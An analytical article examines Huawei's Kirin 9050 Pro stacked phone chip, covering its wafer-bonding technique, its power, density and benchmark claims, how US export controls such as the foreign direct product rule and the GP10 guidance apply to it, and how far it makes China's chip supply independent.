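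Huawei posted a second version of the paper on 3 July, with more manufacturing details and measurements from production chips. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*, this version also describes a move to three or more layers over the next decade. A separate paper in September dealt with heat. The papers all call the chip "Kirin 2026" because Huawei had not yet announced the name Kirin 9050 Pro.

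### How LogicFolding works

LogicFolding is Huawei's main way of shortening the wires. In an ordinary chip, all the transistors lie in one plane with layers of wiring above them, and a signal may travel hundreds of micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) to cross a block. If the two ends of the wire carrying it sit one above the other, the signal travels only a few micrometres. Li and Ma compared the change to moving from a single-storey apartment to a duplex.

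The process has five main steps:

1. Engineers look for the longest, slowest and most power-hungry wires in each block, and divide the block's circuits between an upper and a lower layer.
2. The foundry makes a separate wafer for each layer, complete with transistors and wiring.
3. It polishes the wired side of each wafer flat, leaving small copper pads surrounded by silicon oxide, an insulator.
4. A machine lines up the two wafers face to face, to within half a micrometre, and presses them together. The factory then heats them slowly. The oxide surfaces bond to each other, and the copper pads expand until they fuse.
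5. The factory cuts the joined wafers into chips and packages them.

Engineers call this hybrid bonding because it joins the metal and the insulator at the same time. It doesn't use the solder bumps that connect the dies in many older stacks, so the contacts can be much closer together. The contacts in the Kirin 9050 Pro have a pitch of 1.5 µm. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026), the September paper, gives a pitch of about 10 µm for some of the most advanced commercial stacked chips.

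That difference matters a great deal because the contacts cover an area:

contacts per square millimetre = (1,000 ÷ pitch in µm)²

A 10 µm pitch allows 10,000 contacts per square millimetre, and a 1.5 µm pitch allows about 444,000. Outside analysts measured the die at 121 square millimetres, so a 1.5 µm pitch would allow roughly 54 million contacts, which is consistent with Huawei's figure of more than 50 million.

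Only 10% to 15% of the contacts carry signals. The others probably deliver power, serve as spares or simply hold the wafers together.

Huawei considered the chip's wiring when it chose the contact pitch. The wires in the top layer are 720 nm apart. If the contacts were equally close, each wire could connect straight to the one opposite. With a wider pitch, the wires have to fan out to reach their contacts, which adds back some of the length that stacking removed. The May paper recommends a contact pitch less than about three times the wire pitch, and the chip's 1.5 µm pitch is 2.1 times. Huawei has already made test chips for 2027 with a 1 µm pitch and expects to reach 720 nm within three years.

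Huawei builds the stack by joining whole wafers rather than placing individual dies on a wafer, because wafer-handling machines can position wafers more accurately. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* gives export controls as another reason. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of the equipment for placing single dies, while wafer-bonding machines are easier to get, including from Chinese makers.

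Joining whole wafers has a serious drawback because the factory cannot discard the bad dies first. If half the dies on each wafer worked and the faults were randomly distributed, only a quarter of the finished pairs would work. The May paper lists a yield of "~100%" among its targets for the bonding process, so the figure almost certainly describes the vertical connections, not the finished chips.

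According to He Tingbo's September paper, stacking shortens the wires by 20% in typical cores and by up to 70% on some critical paths (the slowest routes, which limit the clock speed). The wires that distribute the clock signal, which keeps the circuits in step, are among the busiest on a chip. In one block, they became 28% shorter and needed 19,000 buffers instead of 43,600.

Engineers can use the time this saves to raise the clock speed. They can also keep the clock speed the same and lower the voltage, because the time saved makes up for transistors switching more slowly at a lower voltage.

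### Where the power savings come from

The September paper compares the new chip with the Kirin 9030 Pro in two tests. One slows each block of the new chip until it matches the old chip, and the other runs each block at full speed.

| Block | Power at the old chip's performance | Performance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| NPU (AI calculations) | 66% lower | 141% higher |
| GPU (graphics) | 58% lower | 42% higher |
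| Largest CPU core | 41% lower | 18% higher |
| DSP (signal processing) | 25% lower | Not given |

Most of the power a phone chip uses goes into charging and discharging its wires and transistors:

power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

Lowering the voltage saves the most energy because the energy for each calculation depends on the square of the voltage. The NPU needed 0.85 volts in the old chip and needs 0.55 in the new one to do the same work. The square of 0.55 ÷ 0.85 is 0.42, so the lower voltage alone cuts the energy for each calculation by 58%. To reach the full 66% reduction, each calculation must also charge about 19% less capacitance, which is close to the 20% reduction in wire length.

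The NPU can run at such a low voltage mainly because its clock is 63% slower. It makes up for the slower clock with four large cores, where the old chip had one large and two small ones. An ordinary chip could also run four large NPU cores slowly at a low voltage if it had room for them. The 66% therefore reflects the bigger NPU as well as the stacking, and Huawei has not published a test that separates the two effects.

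The largest CPU core is a fairer test, because a task that can only run on one core at a time can't be split among several slower ones. This core's voltage fell from 1.1 V to 0.9 V and its clock speed fell by 9%. Together, these reductions account for a 39% power saving, nearly all of the 41% that Huawei reports from a test using slices of real phone apps.

The Chinese hardware reviewer Geekerwan found a similar improvement. In its tests, which 凤凰网科技 reported on 14 September, the new CPU used over 30% less power than the old one at the same clock speed. Lowering the voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 volts would by itself cut power use by 33%. So the efficiency gain is real, even if Huawei's largest percentage improvements come from blocks that it also made bigger.

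### Whether the stack runs hotter

Engineers usually name heat as the main problem with stacking. Two layers of transistors produce heat in the same small area, and heat from the lower layer has to pass through the upper one to escape.

Huawei says the chip ran cooler than its predecessor for the same work. Temperature depends on how much power each square millimetre uses, and that changed by different amounts across the chip's blocks. The DSP uses 25% less power but covers 40% less area, so its power per square millimetre rose by about a quarter. TechSoda reports that the core area, apparently that of the largest CPU core, shrank to 62.5% of its earlier size. If so, that core's power per square millimetre fell by only about 6%.

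The NPU improved most, with a drop of 73%. That is more than the drop in its power, so the NPU must now cover about 26% more of the chip. This seems to conflict with the paper's statement that folding shrinks the NPU's footprint, though four large cores would need more room.

At full speed, the NPU, GPU and CPU core all use more power per square millimetre than they did in the old chip. He Tingbo acknowledges this and describes the cool operation as Huawei's choice. Her paper reports power but not measured temperatures, apart from a remark that the lower layer runs a few degrees warmer. A long game or video recording in a thin phone would be a harder test of whether the chip stays cool.

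### What Kurnal and Geekerwan found inside

Kurnal's photographs show two dies, each measuring 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or about 121 square millimetres. One would expect equal sizes if a factory joined whole wafers and then cut them.

The upper die, made on N+3, does the computing. The lower die, made on the older N+2, holds cache (small, fast memory that keeps data close to the processor), the input and output circuits, and the circuits that generate clock signals, according to Bùi's report on Geekerwan's teardown. AMD also stacks dies from different process generations in its data-centre chips, so one report on 凤凰网科技 was wrong to call the combination unprecedented in the industry.

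Geekerwan also counted about 80,000 through-silicon vias, metal-filled channels that run through the lower die and connect the stack to the base of the package. They carry power and outside signals to the upper die. Nothing else can occupy the silicon right around a via, so the lower die loses about 8% of its usable area to these gaps. The vias are separate from the 50 million connections Huawei cites, which are the tiny contacts between the dies.

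The two dies together contain about 241 square millimetres of silicon, 72% more than the roughly 140 in the Kirin 9030 Pro. The chip takes up less room in the phone than its predecessor, but the factory has to process more silicon and bond the two dies together.

Whether stacking two dies makes the chip expensive depends on how many pairs work. 凤凰网科技 reported that the analyst Taog_1575 expects each die to have a better yield than the larger Kirin 9030 Pro but suspects that the yield of finished chips is still low. Huawei uses the chip only in the upper Mate 90 models, which is some evidence of a low yield, but phone makers often keep their best chip for their most expensive phones anyway.

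### Split logic, or cache under logic

Huawei's name for the technique suggests that it folds logic, the circuits that calculate. Reviewers who opened the chip found that the lower die contained mostly memory. Downing asked how much logic Huawei had really stacked.

The question matters because splitting the logic of a single block across two dies is much harder than putting cache on a second die, since signals may have to cross between the dies in the middle of a calculation. AMD has sold processors with stacked cache, which it calls 3D V-Cache, for years.

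Huawei's papers allow both interpretations. The May paper defines LogicFolding as dividing "digital, analog, and memory circuits" between layers, and a cache under a core fits that definition. The paper also makes the much stronger claim that Huawei distributes the gates of a critical path across both layers, but it describes this first version as "deliberately conservative" and says it folds only selected paths.

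Bùi's account puts the chip between the two. Each major block spans both dies, including the GPU, NPU and modem. In the largest CPU core, most of the circuits that carry out instructions are on the upper die. The core's two closest caches are on the lower die, directly beneath the circuits that load and store data. 3D V-Cache instead adds a large outer cache that several cores share, and each core keeps its closest caches beside it.

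A rough calculation suggests that moving the caches explains most of the area Huawei saved. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements imply that the private second-level cache takes up about 28% of the largest core in the Kirin 9030. Putting that cache underneath would shrink the core's footprint to 72% of its old size, and moving the smaller first-level cache would shrink it further. Huawei reported a footprint of 62.5% of the old size, so if the new core is otherwise similar, splitting the logic does not account for much of the reduction.

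However, Huawei reports more than 5 million signal contacts, more than caches alone should need. A thousand memory blocks with 500 connections each, for example, would use half a million. But the count is Huawei's own, and one signal may use several contacts.

The Kirin 9050 Pro is most likely mainly a processor with its caches underneath, stacked at a much finer scale than AMD's, with some logic split between the layers along the slowest paths. Heat is a good reason for Huawei to build it that way, because cache generally uses less power than the circuits that calculate and is therefore safer to put in the layer that is harder to cool. Photographs of the dies cannot show how many individual paths cross between them.

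### What 238 million transistors per square millimetre means

Huawei says stacking raised the chip's transistor density from 155 to 238 million transistors per mm², an increase of 53.5%, which the papers round up to 55%. 快科技's *华为麒麟9050 Pro多核反超A17 Pro，差距缩至3年* (2026) called the new density close to that of TSMC's first 3 nm process. Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) compared it with Intel's 18A, but noted analysts' warnings that Huawei's figure might be inflated.

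The comparison with foundries fails even before stacking comes into it. Huawei's 155 for the single-layer Kirin 9030 Pro is already well above the 113.4 that Ahmad and Wagner calculated for its process. The May paper contains the formula that explains the difference:

density = 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

Huawei's formula assumes that every gate-wide strip of a standard cell contains two working transistors. On N+3, where the gates are 57 nm apart and the cells are 228 nm high, this gives 154 million transistors per square millimetre. Ahmad and Wagner's method uses two real circuits, which include gaps and less efficient arrangements, so Huawei's formula gives results about 36% higher for the same silicon. The table shows the results of both methods for each layer.

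| | Ahmad and Wagner's method | Huawei's formula |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of N+3 | 113 | 154 |
| One layer of N+2 | 93 | 126 |
| Both layers, full of logic | 206 | 280 |
| Huawei's figure for the chip | About 175 (converted) | 238 |

The second row also helps explain why some reports in May gave the starting density as 125 instead of 155. King of Computer Media's *Huawei’s latest 2026 Kirin paper claims a process node of only 1.5μm* (2026) lists Huawei's densities as 126 for 2023 and 2024, 155 for 2025 and 238 for 2026. The lower number is therefore for the older N+2 chips, such as the Kirin 9020, and a comparison starting from it covers two generations of progress.

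The September paper says the gain from stacking equals what Huawei achieved in the previous three years by shrinking transistors. The same list undermines this claim, because the increase from 126 to 155 is only 23%. The claim could still be true if Huawei started counting from an earlier process.

Two full layers would reach 280 by Huawei's formula, so 238 is about 85% of what the two processes could hold. Huawei does not explain the gap, but the lower die loses space to vias and input/output circuits, and the company may have counted only the parts of the chip it folded. Both columns in the table also describe ideal packing. The May paper puts the "area utilization" of Kirin chips at 68%, which probably means that about a third of the space for cells is empty.

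Dividing Huawei's figure of 238 by 1.36 gives about 175 on Ahmad and Wagner's scale. They appear to convert Huawei's figures for later chips the same way, since they plot its 2031 target of more than 400 as 295. A single layer of Intel's densest 18A cells reaches about 183 on that scale, so Huawei's two layers together hold slightly fewer transistors in the same area than one layer of Intel's.

Other companies can also stack dies. Ahmad and Wagner calculate a density of 460 million transistors per square millimetre for AMD's MI450X, a data-centre chip that combines two of TSMC's newest processes. Stacking fits more transistors into a given footprint, but it doesn't make them smaller or cheaper.

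*Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports Huawei's claim of 55% more density "at the same process node". If the teardowns are right, "same process node" isn't quite accurate, because half of the silicon is a generation older. The older silicon makes the result a little more impressive as engineering, and makes 155 a less obvious starting point.

### Huawei's speed claims and what they compare

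Huawei's launch figure of 42% compares the new phone with the Mate XTs, which had the Kirin 9020, but some reports used the Kirin 9030 Pro as the baseline. According to TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026), the figure covers the whole device, so software, memory and cooling may all have contributed.

The confusion is understandable because Huawei has given two 42% figures. The second, in the September paper, is for the GPU's frame rate and does compare the chip with the Kirin 9030 Pro.

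Launch coverage also reported gains of 24% for a single CPU core and 52% for all the cores together. These figures fit a comparison with the Kirin 9020 much better than one with the Kirin 9030 Pro. The new chip's top speed of 3.1 GHz is only 12.7% higher than the 9030 Pro's, but exactly 24% higher than the 2.5 GHz Ahmad and Wagner give for the 9020. Huawei's own table lists the 9020 at 2.65 GHz, which would make the increase 17% and leave part of the single-core gain to be explained by the larger caches.

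The multi-core figure is also consistent with Geekerwan's test, which measured a gain of about 20% over the Kirin 9030 Pro. If the total gain since the 9020 is 52%, the 9030 Pro must have been about 27% faster than the 9020, which is plausible for a chip that had an extra core and did more work per clock cycle.

Buyers who upgrade from the old tri-fold to the new one get two years of chip improvements at once. Mate 80 Pro Max owners should expect roughly half the CPU improvement those buyers get, or less.

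### Independent speed tests

Geekerwan published its tests soon after the phone went on sale. The table shows the scores in Geekbench 7, a program that times a set of common computing tasks, first on one core and then on all of them. It also gives the year each chip first appeared in a phone.

| Chip | Year | One core | All cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro | 2025 | 3,421 | 10,099 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | 2024 | 2,520 | 8,571 |
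| Kirin 9050 Pro | 2026 | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| Apple A17 Pro | 2023 | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 2023 | 1,987 | 7,126 |
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 2025 | 1,596 | 6,802 |

Using all its cores, the Kirin 9050 Pro is faster than the 2023 chips from Apple and Qualcomm and comes within 5% of MediaTek's from 2024. On one core, it is slower than all of them. The A19 Pro is nearly twice as fast as the Kirin on one core, but only 24% faster when both use all their cores.

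These scores probably understate the Kirin's performance. The benchmark had not yet been adapted to HarmonyOS, the phone limited the clock speed of the larger cores during the test, and a thin folding phone is hard to cool. 凤凰网科技 estimates that the chip's actual performance is 10% to 15% above the scores. A 15% increase would bring the single-core score to about 2,085, enough to pass the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 but not the A17 Pro.

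The same article also gives a multi-core loss of 15% to 35% in everyday use. Correcting for a loss at the upper end of that range would put the Kirin well ahead of the A19 Pro. Nothing else in the tests supports that, so the corrections are less trustworthy than the scores.

Geekerwan found that the chip ran games about as fast as Qualcomm's 2024 Snapdragon 8 Elite while using considerably less power. The power result is more informative because many games cap their frame rate, and two chips that both reach the cap look equally fast even if one could run much faster.

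The chip would probably be much slower than newer Qualcomm chips in a graphics test without a cap. Ahmad and Wagner found the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, from 2025, about 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast as the Kirin 9030 Pro in two graphics tests. Huawei's 40% improvement would reduce that to between 1.7 and 2.3 times.

The published ranking did not include Apple's A20 Pro or Xiaomi's XRING chips. The A20 Pro's predecessor already beats the Kirin comfortably, so the A20 Pro's lead is probably larger. Xiaomi's chips would make an interesting comparison because Xiaomi is also a Chinese designer but can use foreign foundries that are closed to Huawei.

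Power consumption is still Huawei's bigger weakness. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, one of Apple's small efficiency cores using 1 watt was 20% faster than the Kirin 9030 Pro's largest core using 4.5 watts. If Huawei's 41% saving carried over to that test, its core would need about 2.7 watts for the same work. That would be a large improvement in one year, but still more than twice the power Apple's core used to run faster.

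### How many years behind

The research firm Bernstein estimated in September that the Kirin 9050 Pro is about three years behind Apple, down from about four for the previous chip. 快科技 reports that the estimate was accompanied by a multi-core score for the Kirin chip that was higher than that of the A17 Pro, which Apple released exactly three years earlier. Bernstein called the chip an underrated breakthrough, but said Huawei still has to solve yield and heat problems in mass production.

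Three years is a fair estimate of the gap in multi-core speed, and Geekerwan's scores are consistent with it. The gap is much wider in single-core speed, which phones also depend on heavily, for example when opening an app. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison of whole-number calculations, Apple's M1 core from 2020 was 57% faster than the largest core in the Kirin 9030 Pro. Huawei has since improved single-core speed by about 14%, which would still leave Apple's 2020 core more than a third faster.

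## When US law treats a foreign chip as American

US export law probably covers the Kirin 9050 Pro, even if every part in it comes from Asia, because SMIC very probably made it on American machines. But the United States has little power over a sale between two companies inside China.

### Three ways to come under US control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out which items are "subject to the EAR", meaning that the bureau claims authority over them. There are three main ways for an item to qualify:

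1. It is in the United States, even if only passing through, or it originated there and is now somewhere else.
2. A company made it abroad but built in more than a set share of controlled American content.
3. A company made it abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose equipment derives from such technology.

Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will receive it. Almost any such item needs one if Huawei will receive it. After the first listings in May 2019, BIS added 46 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List that August and another 38 in August 2020, according to BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). The last 38 were mostly cloud businesses and research laboratories outside the United States.

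The seller's nationality alone does not determine whether a chip is subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In June 2019 the American memory maker Micron resumed some shipments to Huawei after concluding that those products were not subject to the EAR. But a chip made by a Chinese foundry for a Chinese customer can be subject to the regulations.

### Counting the American content

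The rule on American content is called the de minimis rule, after a Latin phrase for things too small to matter. The threshold is 25% of the item's value for most goods going to most countries, including China, and 10% for embargoed countries such as Cuba and Iran.

Suppose a German company sells a measuring instrument for $1,000, and controlled American chips inside it account for $200, or 20%, of that price. At that share, the instrument is subject to the EAR if the company ships it to Iran, but not if it ships it to China.

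Only "controlled" content counts toward the total, meaning American parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination country. An American chip that needs no licence for China, for example, is not counted. The exporter therefore has to look up each American part's export classification before adding up the values, as CustomsMobile's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules* explains.

The result also depends on which item someone is shipping. TechInsights put the memory in Huawei's 2025 tri-fold phone at $69.09 and the processor at $90.12. If that memory had been American and controlled, it would have made up 43% of the value of a package containing only those two parts, well above the threshold. In a finished phone selling for $2,980, the same memory would make up 2.3% of the value.

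In practice the count would probably be zero in both cases, because ordinary phone memory does not normally need a licence for China. An American company would still need a licence to ship memory from the United States to Huawei, because Huawei is on the Entity List.

Some goods have no threshold for US content. Certain advanced chipmaking machines bound for China can fall under the EAR if they contain even one American chip, although BIS exempts some exporting countries.

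### How the 2020 rule stopped TSMC

The United States used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. Rules based on American origin or American content would not have stopped the supply, because TSMC made the Kirin 9000 in Taiwan and the die needed no American part.

A "direct product" is the immediate result of using a technology or a program. If engineers use American technology to build an etching machine, the machine is a direct product of that technology. The Huawei rule also covers whatever a factory makes with the machine.

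The rule applies if even one "major component" of the plant is a direct product of listed American technology, even if that component was made outside the United States. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The rule covers wafers as well as finished chips, so a foundry cannot avoid it by handing over unfinished wafers.

The May 2020 version of the rule covered only Huawei's own designs, but the American law firm Davis Polk noted that it applied to transfers within a country as well as to exports and re-exports.

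Since BIS widened the rule that August, it has applied if the supplier knows that Huawei is a party to the transaction, for example as the buyer or end user. It also applies if the supplier knows that the item will go into, or be used to develop or produce, something Huawei makes, buys or orders. Winston & Strawn, another law firm, pointed out that the change covered goods that had previously been outside US jurisdiction by the time they reached Huawei.

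The rule applied to TSMC's Kirin chips in four steps:

1. TSMC used American machines that were essential to its production.
2. The wafers from that production were therefore products of a covered plant.
3. TSMC knew that HiSilicon, a listed Huawei company, had ordered them.
4. The chips were therefore subject to the EAR, and TSMC needed a US licence to ship them from Taiwan to Huawei.

None of these steps depends on what is inside the chip, so removing American parts, as Huawei had done in the Mate 30, did not help. Only a factory without the American machines would have helped, and Huawei did not control which machines TSMC used.

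TSMC, a Taiwanese company, could in theory have ignored the rule, but it needed American suppliers for new machines and spare parts, and many of its largest customers were American. Losing American equipment would have endangered its whole business, a much greater risk than losing Huawei as a customer.

### Applying the rules to the Kirin 9050 Pro

BIS does not appear to have published a decision on the Kirin 9050 Pro. The results in the table are inferences from the text of the rules and the evidence about how the chip was made.

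| Test | Is the chip subject to the EAR? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| American origin or location | Probably not | Where the foundry and the memory maker produced the dies, and whether the phone is in the United States |
| American content | Probably not | The value of any controlled American parts in the package |
| Direct product | Very probably | Whether SMIC used an essential machine derived from listed American technology, or HiSilicon used listed American software |

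SMIC very probably made both logic dies in China, so they did not originate in the United States. But the EAR also covers foreign-made items while they are in the country, so a Mate XT 2 is subject to it at least while its owner changes planes in Los Angeles.

**Content.** Even if the package contained an American part, that part would count only if it needed a licence for the destination.

Whether the direct product rule covers the chip depends only on the machines and software used to make it, because Huawei ordered the chip and SMIC obviously knew that. SMIC very probably used some American machines, and under the rule it doesn't matter when SMIC bought them or whether it bought them legally. An ASML lithography machine could also bring the chip under the rule if the machine derives from listed American technology, which is plausible because many of ASML's light sources come from San Diego.

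To keep the chip outside the EAR, SMIC would have needed a production line with no essential machines of this kind, even for testing the finished chips, and HiSilicon would have had to design the chip without listed American software.

In one respect, US export law is more lenient than a strict reading of "no American technology". The EAR does not cover technology in published patents, so Huawei's licence to use Qualcomm's patents does not bring the Kirin's modem under US control.

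A second direct product rule covers advanced chips for data centres, and it could apply to the Kirin through a presumption that BIS introduced in 2025. The presumption covers logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with transistors that are not flat, as the Kirin's are not because they have upright fins. When a foundry or packaging company exports or transfers such a chip, BIS presumes that it is a data-centre chip, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Companies can overcome the presumption in several ways, for instance if the designer is on an approved list, but BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduced the options for designers in countries such as China. The presumption makes little practical difference for the Kirin, because the Huawei rule is enough on its own.

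### Whether anyone broke the rules

If the chip is subject to the EAR, SMIC needed a US licence to deliver it to Huawei, even though both companies are in China. The EAR also regulates a change of end user within one foreign country, which it calls an in-country transfer.

BIS does not publish individual licences, so outsiders cannot rule out that SMIC had one, though this is very unlikely. In 2024 the United States revoked some of the licences that American companies still had for Huawei, and approving a new flagship chip from a Chinese foundry at the same time would make little sense.

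SMIC therefore probably broke US rules when it supplied the Kirin 9050 Pro. This conclusion rests on indirect evidence about the machines, and no US court or agency appears to have made such a finding about this chip. The companies that sold SMIC the machines did not necessarily break the law. An American company could have legally sold SMIC an etching machine in 2020, and SMIC could have breached the Huawei rule years later by using it to make the Kirin.

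SMIC may not have broken Chinese law. The EAR's only provision for such a conflict is that following one country's rules does not excuse anyone from following the other's.

### What the United States can enforce in China

US law allows BIS to investigate abroad, but its regulations commit it to respecting the host country's laws as far as possible. Chinese officials are very unlikely to let American inspectors into SMIC's most advanced factory to check which machines made a Huawei chip.

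The bureau has leverage mainly over companies that need something from the United States. It can fine them or bar them from receiving American goods, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. These threats worked on TSMC but work less well on SMIC, which has been on the Entity List since December 2020 and so has less to lose. The rule that ended TSMC's shipments to Huawei within four months has not stopped SMIC from supplying Huawei with flagship phone chips since 2023.

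The United States has therefore concentrated on the companies that supply Chinese factories. In December 2024 BIS extended the direct product approach to certain chipmaking machines made outside the United States and sent to China. Some are covered only because they contain a chip made in a factory that uses American equipment, and almost all modern machines contain such a chip. BIS exempts some countries, so the effect on a Dutch or Japanese machine depends on those exemptions and on Dutch or Japanese export controls.

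In September 2025, BIS published another rule, which would have made it harder for listed companies to buy through subsidiaries. It automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. BIS suspended the rule that November, and the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Until then, a new Huawei subsidiary is not automatically on the list. A supplier still needs a licence for a covered item if it knows the item will end up in a Huawei product.

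### The 2025 guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

BIS has taken its strongest position on Huawei's Ascend chips, which run AI models in data centres. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, published on 13 May 2025, names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

BIS considers it likely that the designer of such chips used American software, that the factory used equipment derived from American technology, or both. In its view, a licence was then probably necessary when the designer sent its files to the factory and again when the factory delivered the chips. The involvement of a company such as Huawei could be another reason for needing one. Since BIS assumes that nobody had these licences, it presumes that someone broke the rules in making the chips.

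That presumption can also expose customers to liability under General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to deal in an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. Dealing includes buying, selling, financing, storing, transporting, servicing and using the item. Penalties can include fines and imprisonment.

Because the prohibition depends on knowledge, publishing the guidance had legal consequences. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) describes the guidance as notice to everyone, in the United States and abroad, that the chips probably came from a violation. A company that bought Ascend chips afterwards would find it hard to argue that it did not know this.

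The Commerce Department first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon replaced this statement with a warning about the risks of using them, but its guidance still contained the presumption of a violation.

China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls. On 21 May it warned that any organisation or person who carried out or helped carry out the US measures could be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A company with business in both countries could therefore risk American penalties for using the chips and Chinese penalties for refusing to use them because of the US measures.

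BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the guidance since, and in November 2026 it removed one doubt about the legal basis. The guidance relies partly on the direct product rule for data-centre chips applying worldwide. That scope came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls from January 2025 that BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says companies had since been unsure which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule were still valid. The new rule, in force since 19 November, repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide scope.

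### What this means for buyers outside China

The guidance tells anyone who plans to deal in a Chinese data-centre chip without a BIS authorisation to first ask the supplier to confirm that there was permission to send the production technology to the factory and to send the chip back. Huawei probably cannot confirm either. BIS makes an exception for people who obtain a chip only to analyse it, so a laboratory can cut open an Ascend chip even though using one in a data centre could break US export rules.

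The guidance does not name the Kirin 9050 Pro, and its presumption covers data-centre chips. But General Prohibition 10 itself applies to anything subject to the EAR. Read literally, it would bar a shop in Dubai from stocking the Mate XT 2 if the owner knew that SMIC had supplied the processor without a required licence. It would also bar a customer with the same knowledge from using the phone.

BIS does not appear to have pursued anyone for buying or using a Huawei phone on these grounds. It would have to show what the buyer knew, and it has little reason to pursue individual phone owners. The risk is larger for a bank, mobile operator or retail chain with business in the United States. That risk would grow considerably if BIS extended its presumption to the Kirin, and BIS has said it will update its list of chips as needed.

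### The argument over applying US law abroad

Critics object that the United States is regulating trade outside its jurisdiction. A state normally has authority over what happens on its territory and what its citizens do elsewhere. When SMIC delivers a chip to Huawei, the seller, the buyer and the goods are all in China, and the only American connection may be a machine that SMIC has owned for years.

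American allies made the same objection in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that their origin gave the United States no authority over whoever held them abroad. The administration lifted the measures within five months.

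Defenders of such rules argue that export controls would be nearly useless without them, since Huawei could still order chips from TSMC after its 2019 listing. BIS justified the August 2020 rule as a way to limit the use of American technology to design and produce items abroad for companies it considers a threat. Defenders can also argue that nobody has to buy American equipment, and that buyers know it comes with export conditions.

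That argument is convincing for machines that a foundry buys today. It is weaker for the machines TSMC already had in May 2020, because TSMC could not have agreed to a rule on Huawei that did not exist when it bought them. It is weakest for someone in a third country who buys a finished phone and has never dealt with an American supplier.

China has also used the method it criticises. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if they contained Chinese rare earths or if their makers had used Chinese rare-earth technology. The threshold for Chinese content was 0.1% of a product's value, compared with 25% for most goods under US rules. China suspended the rules a month later.

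## How far the chip makes China independent

The Kirin 9050 Pro shows that China can keep making a modern phone processor despite American opposition. But China can't yet make as many advanced chips as it wants. The shortage is worse for AI chips, which have to be made in the same factories and also need a kind of memory that Chinese companies have only begun to produce.

### Independence, self-sufficiency and parity

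A country's chip supply is independent if outsiders cannot cut it off, and self-sufficient if the country makes everything at home, including the chipmaking machines. The country has reached parity if its chips are as good as the best in the world.

A country can have parity in chipmaking without independence or self-sufficiency. Taiwan has parity because TSMC makes the world's most advanced chips, but TSMC needs Dutch and American machines. A country that made only simple chips on its own machines would be independent and self-sufficient, but far from parity.

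A country can sometimes be independent without making everything itself, because a buyer with several suppliers in different countries is hard to cut off. Huawei has bought phone memory from both Samsung in South Korea and CXMT in China, so it could probably keep selling phones if Samsung stopped supplying it.

Independence is also a matter of degree. Outsiders could probably reduce SMIC's output of Kirin chips only gradually, but even a supply that nobody could cut off might be too small to meet demand.

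### What the Chinese government wants

China's legislature passed the current five-year plan on 12 March 2026, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The plan runs to 2030. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, one of the plan's 18 parts is about "technology self-reliance", and the plan's core principles include preparing for worst-case scenarios. The US Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that the plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign science and technology.

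Chips are among the technologies these measures cover, but Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026), a consultancy's newsletter, found that the plan mentions AI far more often than integrated circuits. The plan also has a separate chapter on computing power. Kreab concluded that the government now judges success less by self-sufficiency in chips and more by how widely China uses the technology.

China missed the best-known target of its older approach. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, aimed to meet 70% of the country's chip demand with domestic production by 2025. Most estimates put the actual share well below half.

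The state also invests directly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. Its third phase, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two phases together.

The government also influences what companies buy. In December 2025 Reuters reported that chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity had to show that at least half their equipment would be Chinese. The rule does not appear in any published regulation, and officials reportedly relax it for advanced production lines because China does not yet make some of the machines they need. The rule therefore probably has the least effect on lines like the one that makes the Kirin.

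Reuters reported in November 2025 that China was requiring new state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips, and projects at an early stage to remove any foreign ones. These orders guarantee Huawei some customers even when a foreign chip is better, so its sales in China are weak evidence that its AI chips match foreign ones.

China has had its best results with simple chips. Wang (2026) reports in *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* that Chinese factories produced 484 billion chips in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015. That total counts a part worth a few cents the same as a phone processor. Hsiao (2026) argues in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese foundries have shown they can fill their factories and make money on older processes, mostly with Chinese customers. They have not closed the gap in lithography,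 high-end measuring equipment or the most advanced chips.

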